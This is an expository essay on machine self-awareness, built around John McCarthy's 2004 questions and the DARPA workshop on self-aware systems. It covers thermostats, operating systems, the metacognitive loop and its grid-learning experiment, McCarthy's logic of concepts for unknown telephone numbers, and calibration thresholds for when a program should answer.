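# Do Tutoring Programs, Lunar Explorers and Self-Driving Cars Need Self-Awareness, and What Is the Simplest Self-Aware System?

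## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

In the early 2000s, some computer scientists began to call a machine self-aware if it has information about itself and uses it. A phone that records its battery level and dims the screen when the level drops is self-aware to a small degree. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s and designed the programming language Lisp, was among other things concerned with how much more self-awareness a working machine needs. On the last slide of *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, dated 9 August 2004, McCarthy (2004) asked whether self-awareness is required by "the lunar explorer", the self-driving cars in "the recent DARPA contest", or an online tutoring program, such as one that teaches chemistry. He also asked what the simplest self-aware system is.

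DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds research for the United States military. The contest was presumably the race for driverless vehicles that it had held in the Mojave Desert that March. McCarthy named no particular lunar explorer. His other questions are more technical. He asked where a program's tracing and journaling of its own steps involves self-awareness, whether self-awareness always involves self-monitoring, how it differs from awareness of other agents, and whether it requires a special form of representation or architecture. He also asked whether every self-aware reasoner has to deal with a problem that logicians call referential opacity. Suppose a program records that it does not know Mike's telephone number, which is 321-758000. Ordinary logic allows equals to be swapped, so "Mike's telephone number" can be replaced with the number itself. The result is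 the statement that the program does not know 321-758000, which makes no sense. McCarthy listed all these questions without answers.

### The workshop of April 2004

DARPA was looking for machines that could learn from their own past, and it hoped to develop a "cognitive" personal assistant. Nextgov's *DARPA aims for machine cognition* (2004) reports a speech from that March by Ronald Brachman, director of the agency's information processing technology office, who called the computers of the day "creatures of ignorance". Researchers were already writing position statements for a workshop on self-aware systems. One of these, Shapiro's *Interests and Background Relevant to Self-Aware Computer Systems* (2004), is dated 13 February and describes his interest in robots and software agents that can hold a conversation in ordinary language.

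McCarthy (2004) drafted *Notes on Self-Awareness* between October 2003 and 11 April 2004. He wanted to find forms of self-awareness that would be useful in a machine, and forms that lie on the road to human-level AI. He took ideas from human introspection because one can test each idea by considering a program that implements it. He did not want to copy people wholesale, because he thought many aspects of human self-awareness are bugs.

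McCarthy chaired the workshop, which met in Washington on 27 and 28 April 2004. Three participants, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, issued *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* in January 2007. The report describes an area of basic research in which people were only starting to work out what self-awareness in a machine would be and what it would be good for. Its definitions are still a convenient place to begin.

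### Programs that go on running

McCarthy wrote in his notes that self-awareness is unlikely to be feasible or useful in a program that "just computes an answer", and more likely to be both in programs that maintain a persistent activity. Amir and colleagues adopted this condition, expecting self-awareness to be of interest only for "long-lived programs", which operate over a period of time and interact with the world or with other programs.

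He gave an example rather than an argument. Pat is driving to work, a habitual trip that takes hardly any attention. On the way, Pat becomes aware of needing cigarettes and of being about to pass a shop that sells them. Together with the awareness of driving to work, this leads Pat to stop at the shop. The example depends on an activity already under way that new self-knowledge can redirect. A program that multiplies two numbers and halts has no ongoing activity to redirect. This is also why McCarthy named an interrupt system as the main technical requirement. Such a system is hardware that can break into a running program at set times, so that a higher-level program can inspect the lower one and change its course.

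McCarthy had trouble finding a computer that did anything like what Pat does. He considered an operating system that tracks the resources a user's program consumes, but conceded that the cases he knew of were trivial. By August he had a better example. His slides describe AutoCar1, an imaginary self-driving car that is taking a man named John home from the office when it detects that it is low on fuel. A standing rule requires the car to ask before stopping for fuel, so it asks.

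All three of McCarthy's kinds of system can meet the condition. An explorer and a car have to keep running for hours or days, and a tutoring program usually follows a student through a series of lessons. A chemistry program that balances a single equation on request and then stops would not meet it. The operating system does meet it, so meeting the condition shows little. Persistence is a reason to look for self-awareness in a program, but it does not establish that the program has any or has a use for more.

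### Four terms

The weakest of the four terms is *self-model*, which means stored information about a system that the system itself uses to choose what to do or say. A printer that counts the pages it has printed since the last toner change, and uses the count to decide whether to display a warning before a long job, has a self-model containing one number. A serial number stored in the printer's memory is also information about the printer, but it is not a self-model if the printer never uses it to choose what to do or say.

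*Self-monitoring* is checking one's own internal processes, and intervening in them, for a purpose. A laptop does it when it measures its processor's heat and slows the processor down. Under Amir and colleagues' definition, the system need not be able to reason about what it finds, or to reason at all, and they give operating systems and insects as examples. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, has a nearly identical definition and adds thermostats. A thermostat measures the room, so it fits the definition only if the room, or the whole heating system, counts as part of the thing that monitors itself. McCarthy had anticipated this difficulty. He noted that a human being ends at the skin, but that the boundary of a computer system may be somewhat arbitrary, which makes the line between self-awareness and other awareness arbitrary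 as well. One therefore has to define the boundary of a very simple machine before judging whether it is self-aware.

A system capable of *self-explanation* can recount and justify its own actions and inferences. A navigation app does this in a modest way when it reports that it chose the longer route because a road is closed. This ability, too, may be shallow. Schubert's example is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from about 1970, which moved simulated blocks and could answer questions about why it had moved them. Schubert judged that it did not really understand its own explanations.

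*Explicit self-awareness* is the demanding notion, and the workshop concentrated on it. Amir and colleagues require a full self-model covering, for example, the system's history, current situation, abilities, goals and knowledge, and even its knowledge of what others know about its knowledge. The system must be able to use this model in its general reasoning and to communicate it. The only everyday examples are people. An electrician who is asked to install solar panels recalls that she has never done it, works out that a short course would qualify her, tells the customer so and proposes a date next month. She uses the same self-knowledge in remembering, planning and talking to the customer. Schubert especially insists that self-knowledge must not be kept separate, and that the system must be able to draw the same inferences from it as from all its other knowledge.

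Amir and colleagues borrowed a comparison from McCarthy to show what a self-aware system could do that others cannot. Unlike a fish, a self-aware swimming robot could review its past swimming while at rest to swim better next time, take instruction from a more experienced swimmer, and think about how to design a better one.

They also ruled that self-monitoring and self-explanation do not by themselves amount to self-awareness. This is a choice about how to use the word, and McCarthy used it more loosely. His slides list battery state and remaining memory under "easy self-awareness". The choice largely determines the answer to his question about the simplest self-aware system. Many household devices are candidates under his usage, but if the word means explicit self-awareness, the only candidates in 2004 were a handful of research programs, none of which met more than part of the definition.

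### What it means to need self-awareness

McCarthy asked what a tutor or an explorer "needs" and "requires", and these verbs are at least as unclear as the noun "self-awareness". In the workshop report, Amir and colleagues make several different claims about the need for self-awareness. They introduce their challenge problems, including automated tutoring, as tasks that will require it. In their summary, they say that some forms of self-awareness seem useful and that it can make a system more robust. Elsewhere they grant that robustness does not necessarily require explicit self-awareness, or even general reasoning.

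Saying that a system needs self-awareness can mean that its job is impossible without it. A single machine that does the job without self-awareness would refute this. A weaker claim is that the job is done worse without self-awareness, and showing this requires a comparison. The workshop report describes an example of the weaker claim. KRAKEN, a program from the company Cycorp, collected knowledge by asking its users questions. Early versions did not represent their own goals or why they were asking a particular question, and could not detect that the questions might be annoying the user. KRAKEN still gathered knowledge, but less effectively, so Cycorp had it keep a formal record of the whole exchange that it could reason about. Amir and colleagues give no figures for the improvement.

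A system may also need self-awareness because users or the law require it, even if the job itself does not. Schubert comes close to this point when he argues that explicitly self-aware agents could keep users informed about the assumptions behind a response, in fields such as tutoring and medical advice. Users may have reason to demand this information even when the answer is good without it.

A second confusion is between what a program must represent and what its designer must know. In an example from McCarthy's notes, a reasoning program, T, calls on a specialised theorem prover, T1, that somebody else wrote. T's designer knows little about how T1 works, so McCarthy suggests that T might usefully monitor T1's intermediate results and restart it under different conditions if too many of them are redundant. A designer who understood T1 thoroughly could perhaps choose the right conditions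 beforehand, and T would then have less to monitor.

A tutor that must not teach a topic it covers badly illustrates both distinctions. A chemistry program might have good lessons on acids and poor ones on reaction rates. If its designer knows this, and students choose lessons from a menu, she can delete reaction rates from the menu. The tutor then meets the requirement even though it contains no information about its own weakness, which only the designer knows about.

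If students can type any question they like, the designer might add a table that marks each topic as well or badly covered, which the program consults before it replies. The table is a small self-model, and the designer is still the source of everything in it. McCarthy (1997) wrote in *Todd Moody's Zombies* that a robot's list of goals has to be "observable and not merely obeyable" before the robot can form statements about it. The same distinction affects how much the program can do with its table. The program is only obeying the table if all it does is block questions about reaction rates. The table is also observable if the program can use it to tell a student which topics the program covers badly and to suggest a textbook for those topics.

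The table can be wrong. Schubert prints a session in which a user asks EPILOG, a reasoning program, what it can do, and it answers that it can help to solve transportation problems. Its developers knew this was false, but had supplied the statement to show that the program could use information of that sort. Similarly, a tutor whose table wrongly gave it a good mark for reaction rates would teach them badly and have no reason to stop.

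In the hardest version, the designer does not know which lessons are poor, perhaps because she bought them from several publishers. The program could find out by recording how often students fail a test after each lesson. Self-awareness is still not strictly necessary, since a teacher could go through the results and remove the bad lessons by hand. But that would be slower, and students would sit through more bad lessons in the meantime, so the program needs self-awareness only in the weaker, comparative sense. If the school's contract required the tutor to tell students what it covers badly, the program would need the table even if its lessons got no better.

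### Conscious experience

McCarthy deliberately set aside the question of whether there is anything it feels like to be a tutoring program. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) defined consciousness of self in AI as a program's having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. Philosophers use the word qualia for the felt quality of an experience such as seeing red, and an undifferentiated awareness of self on that model is, according to his notes, not at all what AI needs. In a later version of the paper's abstract, he argued that if the advocates of qualia are right about what qualia are, robots will not need them to exhibit any behaviour that humans exhibit, and behaviour is what an engineer has to produce. Not everyone accepts that self-awareness can be separated from experience. Robohub's *Robot know thyself* calls self-awareness in humans "arguably,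 synonymous with sentience", though its author wants a broader definition for machines. For many philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, every experience already includes a minimal awareness of itself, and anything without experience has at most a set of records about itself. Todd Moody, the philosopher to whom McCarthy was replying in 1997, imagined zombies that behave like people but lack experience, and supposed that they would be puzzled by human talk of consciousness. McCarthy found this inconsistent, since a being that really behaved like a human would talk about consciousness as humans do. The dispute is still open, but it has little bearing on his questions of 2004. Even Moody's zombies would reveal their lack of experience when they talked about consciousness, and a lunar explorer has to act on a low battery reading whichever philosopher is right.

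## Programs that read and check their own state

In the weakest sense of the term, a machine is "self-aware" if it can read some fact about its own state. Very ordinary machines can do this, and some of them show that the ability implies little else about a machine.

### Thermostats, gauges, operating systems and debuggers

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that even a machine as simple as a thermostat has beliefs. In his view, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold,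 too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

McCarthy conceded that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he argued that it applies to thermostats that work differently. One may contain a metal strip that bends and another an electronic sensor, so a description of the mechanism fits only one model, while the three beliefs fit them all. The vocabulary can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; the valve was stuck, so a controller could not shut off the hot water.

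McCarthy did not ascribe any introspective beliefs to the thermostat. It may believe that the room is too hot, but it does not believe that it believes this, and it has no belief even about whether the heat is on. A system can therefore have beliefs, in his liberal sense, without being self-aware. The thermostat by itself has access only to the room's state, not its own. The heating system as a whole had little more access to its own state, since nothing in it registered that the attempt to close the valve had failed. McCarthy's household worked around the fault by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system could physically have done the same. He thought a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report its failures and adapt to them.

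A battery gauge does have access, because the charge it measures belongs to the machine that carries it. But if a golf cart's gauge only moves a needle for the driver to read, the cart doesn't use the information and has no self-model. If an engineer connected the same gauge to a circuit that limits the cart's speed when the charge is low, the cart would have a self-model.

An operating system has far more information about itself. It keeps tables of the programs that are running, the memory each one holds and the processor time each one has had, and it constantly uses them to decide what to run next. This is self-monitoring as Amir and colleagues define it. McCarthy recommended ascribing beliefs to operating systems too, to help whoever has to fix them. If a user complains that a shared computer will not run his program, an engineer can ask whether the system believes that he has just had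 a turn, or that he has used up his quota. She can often test these guesses with little knowledge of the code. The operating system itself applies the quota without checking whether the figure might be wrong, unless somebody has programmed it to check.

Debugging is the extreme case of access to a program's internal state. Colleagues once told Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, that consciousness is a special sort of self-knowledge, an awareness of what one is thinking. Her paper *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness* answers that computer programs have perfect access to all their internal states. If a program has been set up correctly, a programmer can find out at any moment which instruction it is executing and exactly what is in its memory. Debugging software does this every day, yet people do not generally regard it as AI, let alone as conscious. Bryson is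 writing about consciousness, but her argument works equally well against using access to internal states as a test of self-awareness. Humans cannot inspect their own nerve cells, so by that test any program running under a debugger would be more self-aware than a human.

In Bryson's example, the debugger and its user have access to the program's memory, but the program itself may never read most of it. McCarthy was more cautious in his April 2004 notes, writing that every component of a machine's state "can be made accessible" to its program. Someone still has to write the code that reads it. Even with complete access, a program cannot answer every question about itself. McCarthy noted in his slides that a program can simulate itself for any given number of steps but cannot in general work out whether it will ever stop. In his 1979 paper, he gave the reason for a similar limit. If robots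 had a general method of predicting their own future, someone could build a robot that looked up the prediction and then did something else.

Bryson suggests that self-awareness seems significant in people only because so much of the self is hidden from them. Very little of a program has to be hidden from it. Its designer has to decide which facts it should read, when to read them and what to do about them.

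### When a log is more than a record

This helps with McCarthy's question about where tracing and journaling involve self-awareness. A trace lists the steps a program has executed, and a journal is a running record of events or changes. Amir and colleagues list the ability to produce a processing trace, along with battery monitoring, among the simple forms of awareness that systems already have. Calling this awareness is generous if only a programmer reads the trace. Such a trace is like the needle on the golf cart. It becomes part of a self-model when the program reads it and acts differently as a result.

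Many file systems check their own state in a small way. Before the computer changes a file, it writes the intended change in a journal. If the power fails halfway through, the computer reads the journal when it restarts, finds the unfinished change and either completes or cancels it. So it uses information about its own past, but can do so only for this one purpose.

A program that takes instructions about trains uses its records more flexibly. Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), describe a user who types "Send the Boston train to New York", sees the wrong train move, and types "No, send the Boston train to New York". An earlier program, TRAINS-96, would send the same train again. Anderson, who also co-wrote the workshop report, and his colleagues at the University of Maryland built a version that records each step of its interpretation. It first takes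 "the Boston train" to mean the train in Boston, then picks a particular train there. When the user objects, the program can return to the second step and choose a different train, or ask for the train's name if there is no other in Boston.

McCarthy wanted more than this. In his notes, he wished that SNARK, a theorem prover written by Mark Stickel, could observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. A complete log of SNARK's work would contain these lemmas, but the program would also have to compare them, recognise that different formulas are equivalent, and connect the repetition with its slowness. Cycorp's KRAKEN was somewhere in between when Amir and colleagues wrote about it. It kept records of its conversations, but they describe using those records to structure later conversations as still to come.

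### Where the machine ends

A log of a program's own steps is clearly about the program. In other cases, whether a system is checking itself depends on where the system ends, and McCarthy noted that this boundary may be somewhat arbitrary for a computer system. He imagined an operating system that checks whether a user's program is generating candidate passwords. The same code counts as self-monitoring if "the system" means everything running on the computer, but as monitoring something else if it means only the operating system.

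McCarthy considered awareness of being hot similar to awareness that the room is hot, and he doubted that self-observation needs a special mechanism. A sensor and a threshold are enough for both. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the circuit alone whether it monitors itself. She also has to know whether the measured quantity belongs to the system or to its surroundings, which depends on where the system's boundary is drawn.

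There can still be good reasons to put the boundary in one place rather than another. Suppose a heating controller receives a reading of 45 degrees. If the room is that hot, the controller should turn off the heat. If the sensor has failed, it should ignore the reading and call for a repair. A controller that cannot tell these cases apart will mistake a failed sensor for a hot room. For this purpose, it makes sense to count the sensor as part of the controller, along with any other part whose faults require a different response from a change in the weather.

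Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) give another reason to care about the boundary in *The metacognitive loop I*. They argue that a machine does better to monitor itself than the world. The world is vast and always changing, and nobody can know in advance which parts will matter. The machine is relatively small, and its designer knows how to measure its performance. Monitoring that performance will reveal any change in the world that harms it, and other changes are hardly worth recording.

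However, performance depends on both the machine and its surroundings. A delivery robot may be late because of a worn wheel or a closed road, and the lateness alone does not show which. Anderson and colleagues accept that a machine may have to examine the world to find the cause of a problem it has detected, but its search is then limited, and it need not watch everything all the time.

### Two formulas about a low battery

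A gauge gives the present state of the battery. It does not tell the machine how far it can rely on the gauge. McCarthy wrote two formulas that deal with this. The first is for a machine that can count on noticing:

Knows(Machine, (∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

The letter s stands for the present situation and s′ for any situation whatever. In words, the machine knows now that whenever its battery is low, it will be aware of it. The formula for a machine that cannot count on this, perhaps because a sensor is broken, differs only in a "not":

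Knows(Machine, ¬(∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

This machine knows that its battery could be low without its being aware of it.

Suppose two delivery robots are about to start a two-hour round, and neither is showing a low-battery warning. One has a reliable battery sensor and the other has a broken one. The robot with the reliable sensor can infer that its battery is not low, because it would be aware of it if it were. It can also set out without planning further checks, because it knows that it will notice if the charge runs down. The robot with the broken sensor can conclude nothing from the lack of a warning, so it has reason to estimate its charge from the hours since it was last plugged in, or to ask somebody to check. The robots should therefore behave differently, but a gauge alone gives them no basis for doing so. McCarthy saw little use in the sentence "I am aware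 that I am aware", but he expected sentences of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" to be quite useful.

The broken-sensor formula means only that the machine will not always notice a low battery. This is true of a dead sensor and also of one that misses a single low battery in a thousand. The formula does not give the failure rate, which a robot would need to decide how early to turn back.

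A designer could also get much of the same behaviour without logical formulas, by storing one bit that records whether the sensor is working and writing a rule for each value. The formulas are worth using when the machine has to combine them with other knowledge, for instance to plan a route it has never taken.

Neither method explains how the machine detects that the sensor is broken. If the sensor fails and the machine keeps the optimistic formula, it will wrongly conclude that its battery is charged. To notice that the formula no longer holds, it would have to compare what it observes about itself with what it expected. For example, if it had learned that an hour of driving normally uses a tenth of the charge, it could detect the problem when the reading had not changed after an hour on the road.

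### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis made this comparison the basis of a general design called the metacognitive loop. They wanted to fix brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail completely when circumstances differ even slightly from those the designer planned for. In the loop, the program detects that something has departed from its expectations, assesses the problem, and puts a response in place.

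Anderson and Perlis illustrate it with somebody waiting in a restaurant for a friend due at noon. The program stores the expectation that the friend will be in sight at 12:00. After noon, it adds "the friend is in sight" to its beliefs, but its perception has already supplied "the friend is not in sight." A rule that looks for contradictory pairs records this one, which completes the noting step. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Anderson and Perlis use a logic in which each inference takes time, so the program can catch the contradiction before drawing many conclusions from it.

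The program assesses the problem by comparing it with a stored list of problem types. It classifies this one as a missed appointment, for which the first listed response is to telephone the friend. It makes the call and continues to monitor the situation. If nothing on the list matches, the program can still ask for help, proceed by trial and error, put the task on hold, give up or ignore the problem. Anderson and Perlis stress that a program can do better merely by detecting that something is wrong, even if it never identifies what.

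The loop also applies to its own repairs. If a user doesn't answer a question in the expected time, Anderson and Perlis's dialogue program repeats it. If the user still doesn't answer, the program asks whether everything is all right, and then stops expecting a reply. Anderson and Perlis want the loop to remain simple and fast, since a program that reasons deeply about each of its problems could get stuck. The loop treats too much time without progress as a further problem, which forces a decision.

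### An experiment on a grid

The best-documented test of the loop used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Anderson and colleagues put a program on a grid of eight squares by eight, with a reward in each of two opposite corners. The program used a common method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry for every move from every square, and each entry estimates how much reward the move will eventually bring. After each move, the program updates the entry:

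Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the square, a is the move, r is the reward just received and s′ is the square the program has reached. The term max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best move b from there. Anderson and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each experience shifts the entry halfway to the new estimate, and γ to 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay. The program normally makes the move with the highest entry, but one time in twenty it moves at random to explore.

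The program had 10,000 turns to learn where the rewards were. On turn 10,001, the experimenters changed them. In the most severe case, rewards of 10 and −10 swapped corners. In the mildest, rewards of 19 and 21 did. The experimenters tried 22 changes, with 20 runs for each, and followed the program for another 10,000 turns. They measured its performance as a fraction of the reward that a perfect policy would have earned.

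Q-learning can handle such changes by itself, because it never stops updating its table, but it did worse as the changes got bigger (a correlation of −0.85). It has particular trouble when a corner changes from bad to good, because a program that has learned to avoid the corner will enter it only by accident. Even from the next square, the chance of a random move in the right direction is one in eighty.

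Anderson and colleagues then added several versions of the loop. In the simplest, if the program fails to get the expected reward three times in a row, it discards everything it has learned and starts again. A more sensitive version also counts a failure if the program waits three times as long as usual for a reward, or if its average reward falls to 85 per cent of what it expects. Two other versions detect trouble in the same way, but respond by making the program move at random much more often for the next 2,000 turns. The most elaborate version scores each failure for seriousness. If three failures score more than seven in total, it discards what the program has learned. Otherwise it adds exploration in proportion to the score, then gradually reduces it. It also waits 2,000 turns after each response before responding again.

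| Version | Response to three failures | Average performance after the change | Average over the last 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple loop | Starts again | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive loop | Starts again | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Explores heavily for 2,000 turns | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Fading exploration | Explores heavily, then less and less | 0.526 | 0.66 |
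| Elaborate loop | Starts again or explores, depending on the score | 0.567 | – |

The best version therefore earned about 7 per cent more than standard Q-learning overall. In mentioning this research, the workshop report states that even a minimal form of the loop can significantly improve performance. This was true after the larger changes, but across all 22 changes the simple loop raised the average only from 0.530 to 0.545. After the smallest changes it did worse than no loop, because it discarded a table that was still nearly right. The ranking also depends on when one measures performance. Steady exploration came last over the whole period after the change, but it was well ahead of standard Q-learning by the end, once the program could use what it had found.

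False alarms also reduced performance. The sensitive loop sometimes went through three or four complete policies in a single run, although the experimenters had changed the rewards only once. According to Anderson and colleagues, the loop improves performance when D × V is greater than F × I, where D is the number of real problems the program detects, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms and I is the average loss from each. If a good response gains 100 points and an unnecessary one loses 25, the loop improves performance as long as there are fewer than four false alarms for each real problem detected. The inequality leaves out the overhead of running the loop, which the researchers say was virtually nothing in these experiments.

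The experiment supports only the weaker, comparative claim about need. Anderson and colleagues say the loop was helpful here but not necessary, because Q-learning keeps exploring and will eventually adjust. They expect monitoring to be more important in machines that cannot keep learning, or for which a random move could be disastrous. They also tested two other learning methods without the loop, found that these coped with the changes much as Q-learning did, and inferred that the loop would help them equally. They designed the elaborate version after seeing how the earlier versions had done and tested it on the same 22 changes, so its lead might shrink in a world they had not tuned it for.

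Later papers made broader claims for the loop. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* (2007) equated the noting step with the agent's "self-awareness" and discussed an example with an autonomous vehicle. In *A Self-Help Guide For Autonomous Systems* (2008), Anderson, Fults and colleagues presented the loop as a domain-general way to make machines less dependent on their designers. *The Metacognitive Loop* (2010) argued that the human ability to handle anomalies is largely independent of the domain and requires only modest background knowledge and computation, so engineers can build it into machines. Establishing this would require running the same loop in several unrelated domains without retuning it for each, and the grid results don't come from such a test.

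### Who chose the expectations

One might object that the designer still has to choose the expectations in advance. If she can foresee what the program should check, perhaps she could also foresee the problems and build in the solutions, so the program would not need to monitor itself.

Anderson and colleagues answer a version of this objection by saying that designers have tried to build in all the solutions and have repeatedly failed. They cite a race vehicle that kept pushing against a fence it could not detect and a satellite that was lost after turning away from Earth. Nobody had prepared either machine for its particular problem, but a general expectation of forward progress, or of frequent contact with Earth, might have revealed that something was wrong.

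I find this reply fairly convincing as far as it goes.

A vehicle might stop moving because of a fence, deep mud or a broken axle. A designer who programs it to check for forward progress can catch the symptom without having to think of each cause. But it is easy to choose the right check after an accident, and a designer who forgot about fences could also forget to check for progress.

The grid program learned from experience how much reward to expect and how long to wait for it. But the experimenters chose these quantities for it to track, set how far each could depart from its usual value, and decided that three failures should trigger a response. They made some of these choices by trial. Anderson and Perlis report that the time between rewards was an extremely important indicator and that the average reward per turn was not particularly useful. They list how to choose which expectations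 a system should track among the open research problems.

Any program that monitors only its own performance will also miss some changes. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to avoid a blocked corridor by taking a longer route. If somebody clears the corridor, the robot's deliveries will still take as long as it predicts, so it will detect no problem and keep taking the longer route.

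## Programs that know what they do not know

McCarthy's slides include an example in which a machine reasons that it does not know Mike's telephone number and so will have to look it up. One of the most useful things a program can know about itself is that it lacks a piece of information, because that determines what it should do next. A program that has to call Mike and doesn't know that it lacks his number might dial a wrong one or keep searching its memory for it.

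### Mike's telephone number

A contacts app can follow a simple rule: if the field for Mike's number is empty, it offers to search a directory. This rule is enough for one field and one purpose. But a program needs an explicit statement that it does not know the number if it has to combine that fact with other knowledge. For example, if it also knows that Pat has Mike's number and is in the next room, it can conclude that asking Pat would be quicker than searching the directory.

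Referential opacity causes trouble in statements about what a program does not know. Once the program has replaced "Mike's telephone number" with 321-758000, it can't use that description to look up what is missing, because the sentence already contains the digits.

The same substitution can also lead to conclusions that make sense but are false. McCarthy (2000), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, applied a distinction that the logician Gottlob Frege had made in 1892. Suppose Mary and Mike share a telephone. If Pat dialled Mike's number, Pat also dialled Mary's, whether or not Pat realised it. But Pat can know Mike's number without knowing Mary's, because Pat may not know that they share a telephone. A program that made the substitution would wrongly conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, and would send people to Pat for it.

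McCarthy's remedy was to have separate terms for the number and for the concept of the number. He wrote *telephone mike*, in small letters, for the digits, and *Telephone Mike*, with capitals, for the concept "Mike's telephone number". Dialling relates a person to digits, while knowing relates a person to a concept:

know(pat, Telephone Mike)

Mary and Mike share a line, so their numbers have the same digits (telephone mary = telephone mike). The concepts of the two numbers are still different, although they have the same value. The program may replace a term with an equal one, but the formula about Pat contains no term equal to *Telephone Mary*. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, the program would need a further premise, such as that Pat knows the two numbers are the same.

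The program can describe its own ignorance in the same way, as a missing relation between itself and *Telephone Mike*. McCarthy expected to add axioms stating that a person knows a number after hearing it or looking it up, and will dial it when appropriate. With these, a program could infer that it could get the number from the directory.

Other logicians handled the problem with modal logic or quotation marks, both of which restrict when a program may substitute one equal term for another. McCarthy left the rules of logic alone and added concepts as new objects. His approach requires two terms for Mike, two for his number and axioms to connect them, and he gave only examples of those axioms. He also did not settle what a concept is, and he acknowledged that this might make some readers nervous.

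### What counts as knowing

An empty field is an obvious gap, but a program can also store a fact about a number without storing the number. Schubert considers a robot whose memory records that Bill's number is "the easiest phone number". In standard logic, the robot can infer that there is some number it knows to be Bill's, but it can't dial that number unless it also knows which number is the easiest. Schubert therefore counts the robot as knowing Bill's number only if its memory contains the digits. The same problem arises with sums. Someone who asks for 123 + 321 wants 444, not the true statement that 123 + 321 equals 123 + 321.

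A robot can also know things that nobody has stored in it as sentences. It may never have considered whether cats have wings, yet it should be able to answer that they do not. But a robot does not know everything that follows from its beliefs. For example, it may be able to do arithmetic without knowing whether 76,543 is prime.

Schubert and Aaron Kaplan proposed that a robot should count as knowing whatever it can retrieve with a limited amount of computation. Their model of memory has two operations: TELL stores a sentence, and ASK tries to answer a question. ASK may do fairly complex work, such as determining that Copenhagen is north of Rome, but not arbitrarily complex work. To find out whether it knows something, the robot runs ASK on it and concludes that it knows if the result is yes and that it does not if the result is no. When a user asks whether 76,543 is prime, Schubert's imaginary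 robot replies that it does not immediately know, thinks for a moment, and then reports that the number is prime and that now it knows.

This gives the robot a quick and definite way to discover gaps in its knowledge. However, whether it counts as knowing something depends on how long the search may run as well as on what its memory contains, so more computation would let the robot know more. A yes from ASK also shows only that the robot believes something, not that the belief is true. EPILOG would have received a yes for its false belief that it could help with transportation problems.

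### Concluding that nobody phoned

A program can sometimes learn about the world from a gap in its own knowledge. For example, the owner of a household robot comes home and asks whether anyone phoned. The robot has no memory of a call and must decide whether it should answer no.

One common method is to assume "no" whenever the program cannot prove "yes". This works for a railway timetable, which lists every train, so a train that is not listed does not run. A robot's memory may not include every call, since the robot may have been out of earshot. Schubert says the method is extremely hazardous because it hides an assumption of complete knowledge in the program's procedure. He adds that an unlimited search for a proof may never end.

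His robot reaches its answer through beliefs about itself:

1. If it is conscious and within earshot when a phone rings, it will hear the phone.
2. It remembers events as conspicuous as this for at least several days.
3. It was conscious and within earshot for the whole period, according to its own records.
4. It does not remember a call.
5. Therefore there was no call.

The robot gets the fourth step by running ASK on its memory. The first step has the form McCarthy recommended for batteries: if something happens, the machine will be aware of it. Schubert's robot can answer the question about cats in a similar way. It is familiar with cats, it knows all the major body parts of the animals it is familiar with, and it does not know of any wings on a cat.

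The two methods give different answers when the robot's knowledge is incomplete. Suppose the robot was in a garage from two until three and could not have heard the phone. A program that assumes "no" will still report that nobody called. Schubert's robot cannot establish the third step for that hour, so it can report that nobody called, except possibly between two and three.

If the answer is wrong, the owner can check the premises for the false one. Schubert considers this an advantage even when the robot has merely assumed some of them. But the owner can check only the premises that somebody has written down. The argument above also depends on an unlisted premise, that every call makes the phone ring, which is false if the phone is on silent.

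### When to answer

A program whose answers are right only some of the time needs an estimate of its chance of being right and a rule for using that estimate, because "know" and "do not know" are too coarse to describe its answers.

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and deferring to somebody else scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, the average score from answering is

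p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is above zero only when p is greater than 0.75, so the program should answer only then. In general, if a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, the threshold is L / (G + L), which rises as the penalty for mistakes increases.

The rule works well only if the program estimates its chance of being right accurately. If it estimates 0.8, it will answer, for an expected gain of 0.2 points per question. If the true chance is 0.6, it will instead lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. Over 100 questions, it would gain 60 points for right answers and lose 120 for wrong ones. An estimate that is too low also hurts the score. If the program estimates 0.7 and the true chance is 0.9, it will defer each time and miss an average gain of 0.6 points.

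In both cases the program is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated program is right 80 per cent of the time when it states a confidence of 80 per cent, and likewise for other levels. But calibration alone is not enough. Suppose two programs would each get 70 of 100 questions right. One states 70 per cent for every question. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is always below the threshold, so it answers nothing and scores zero. The other states 90 per cent for half the questions and 50 per cent for the rest, and is right at those rates. It answers only the 50 questions for which it states 90 per cent, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and scores 30 points. It does better because it can discriminate between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong.

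### Language models' estimates of their own success

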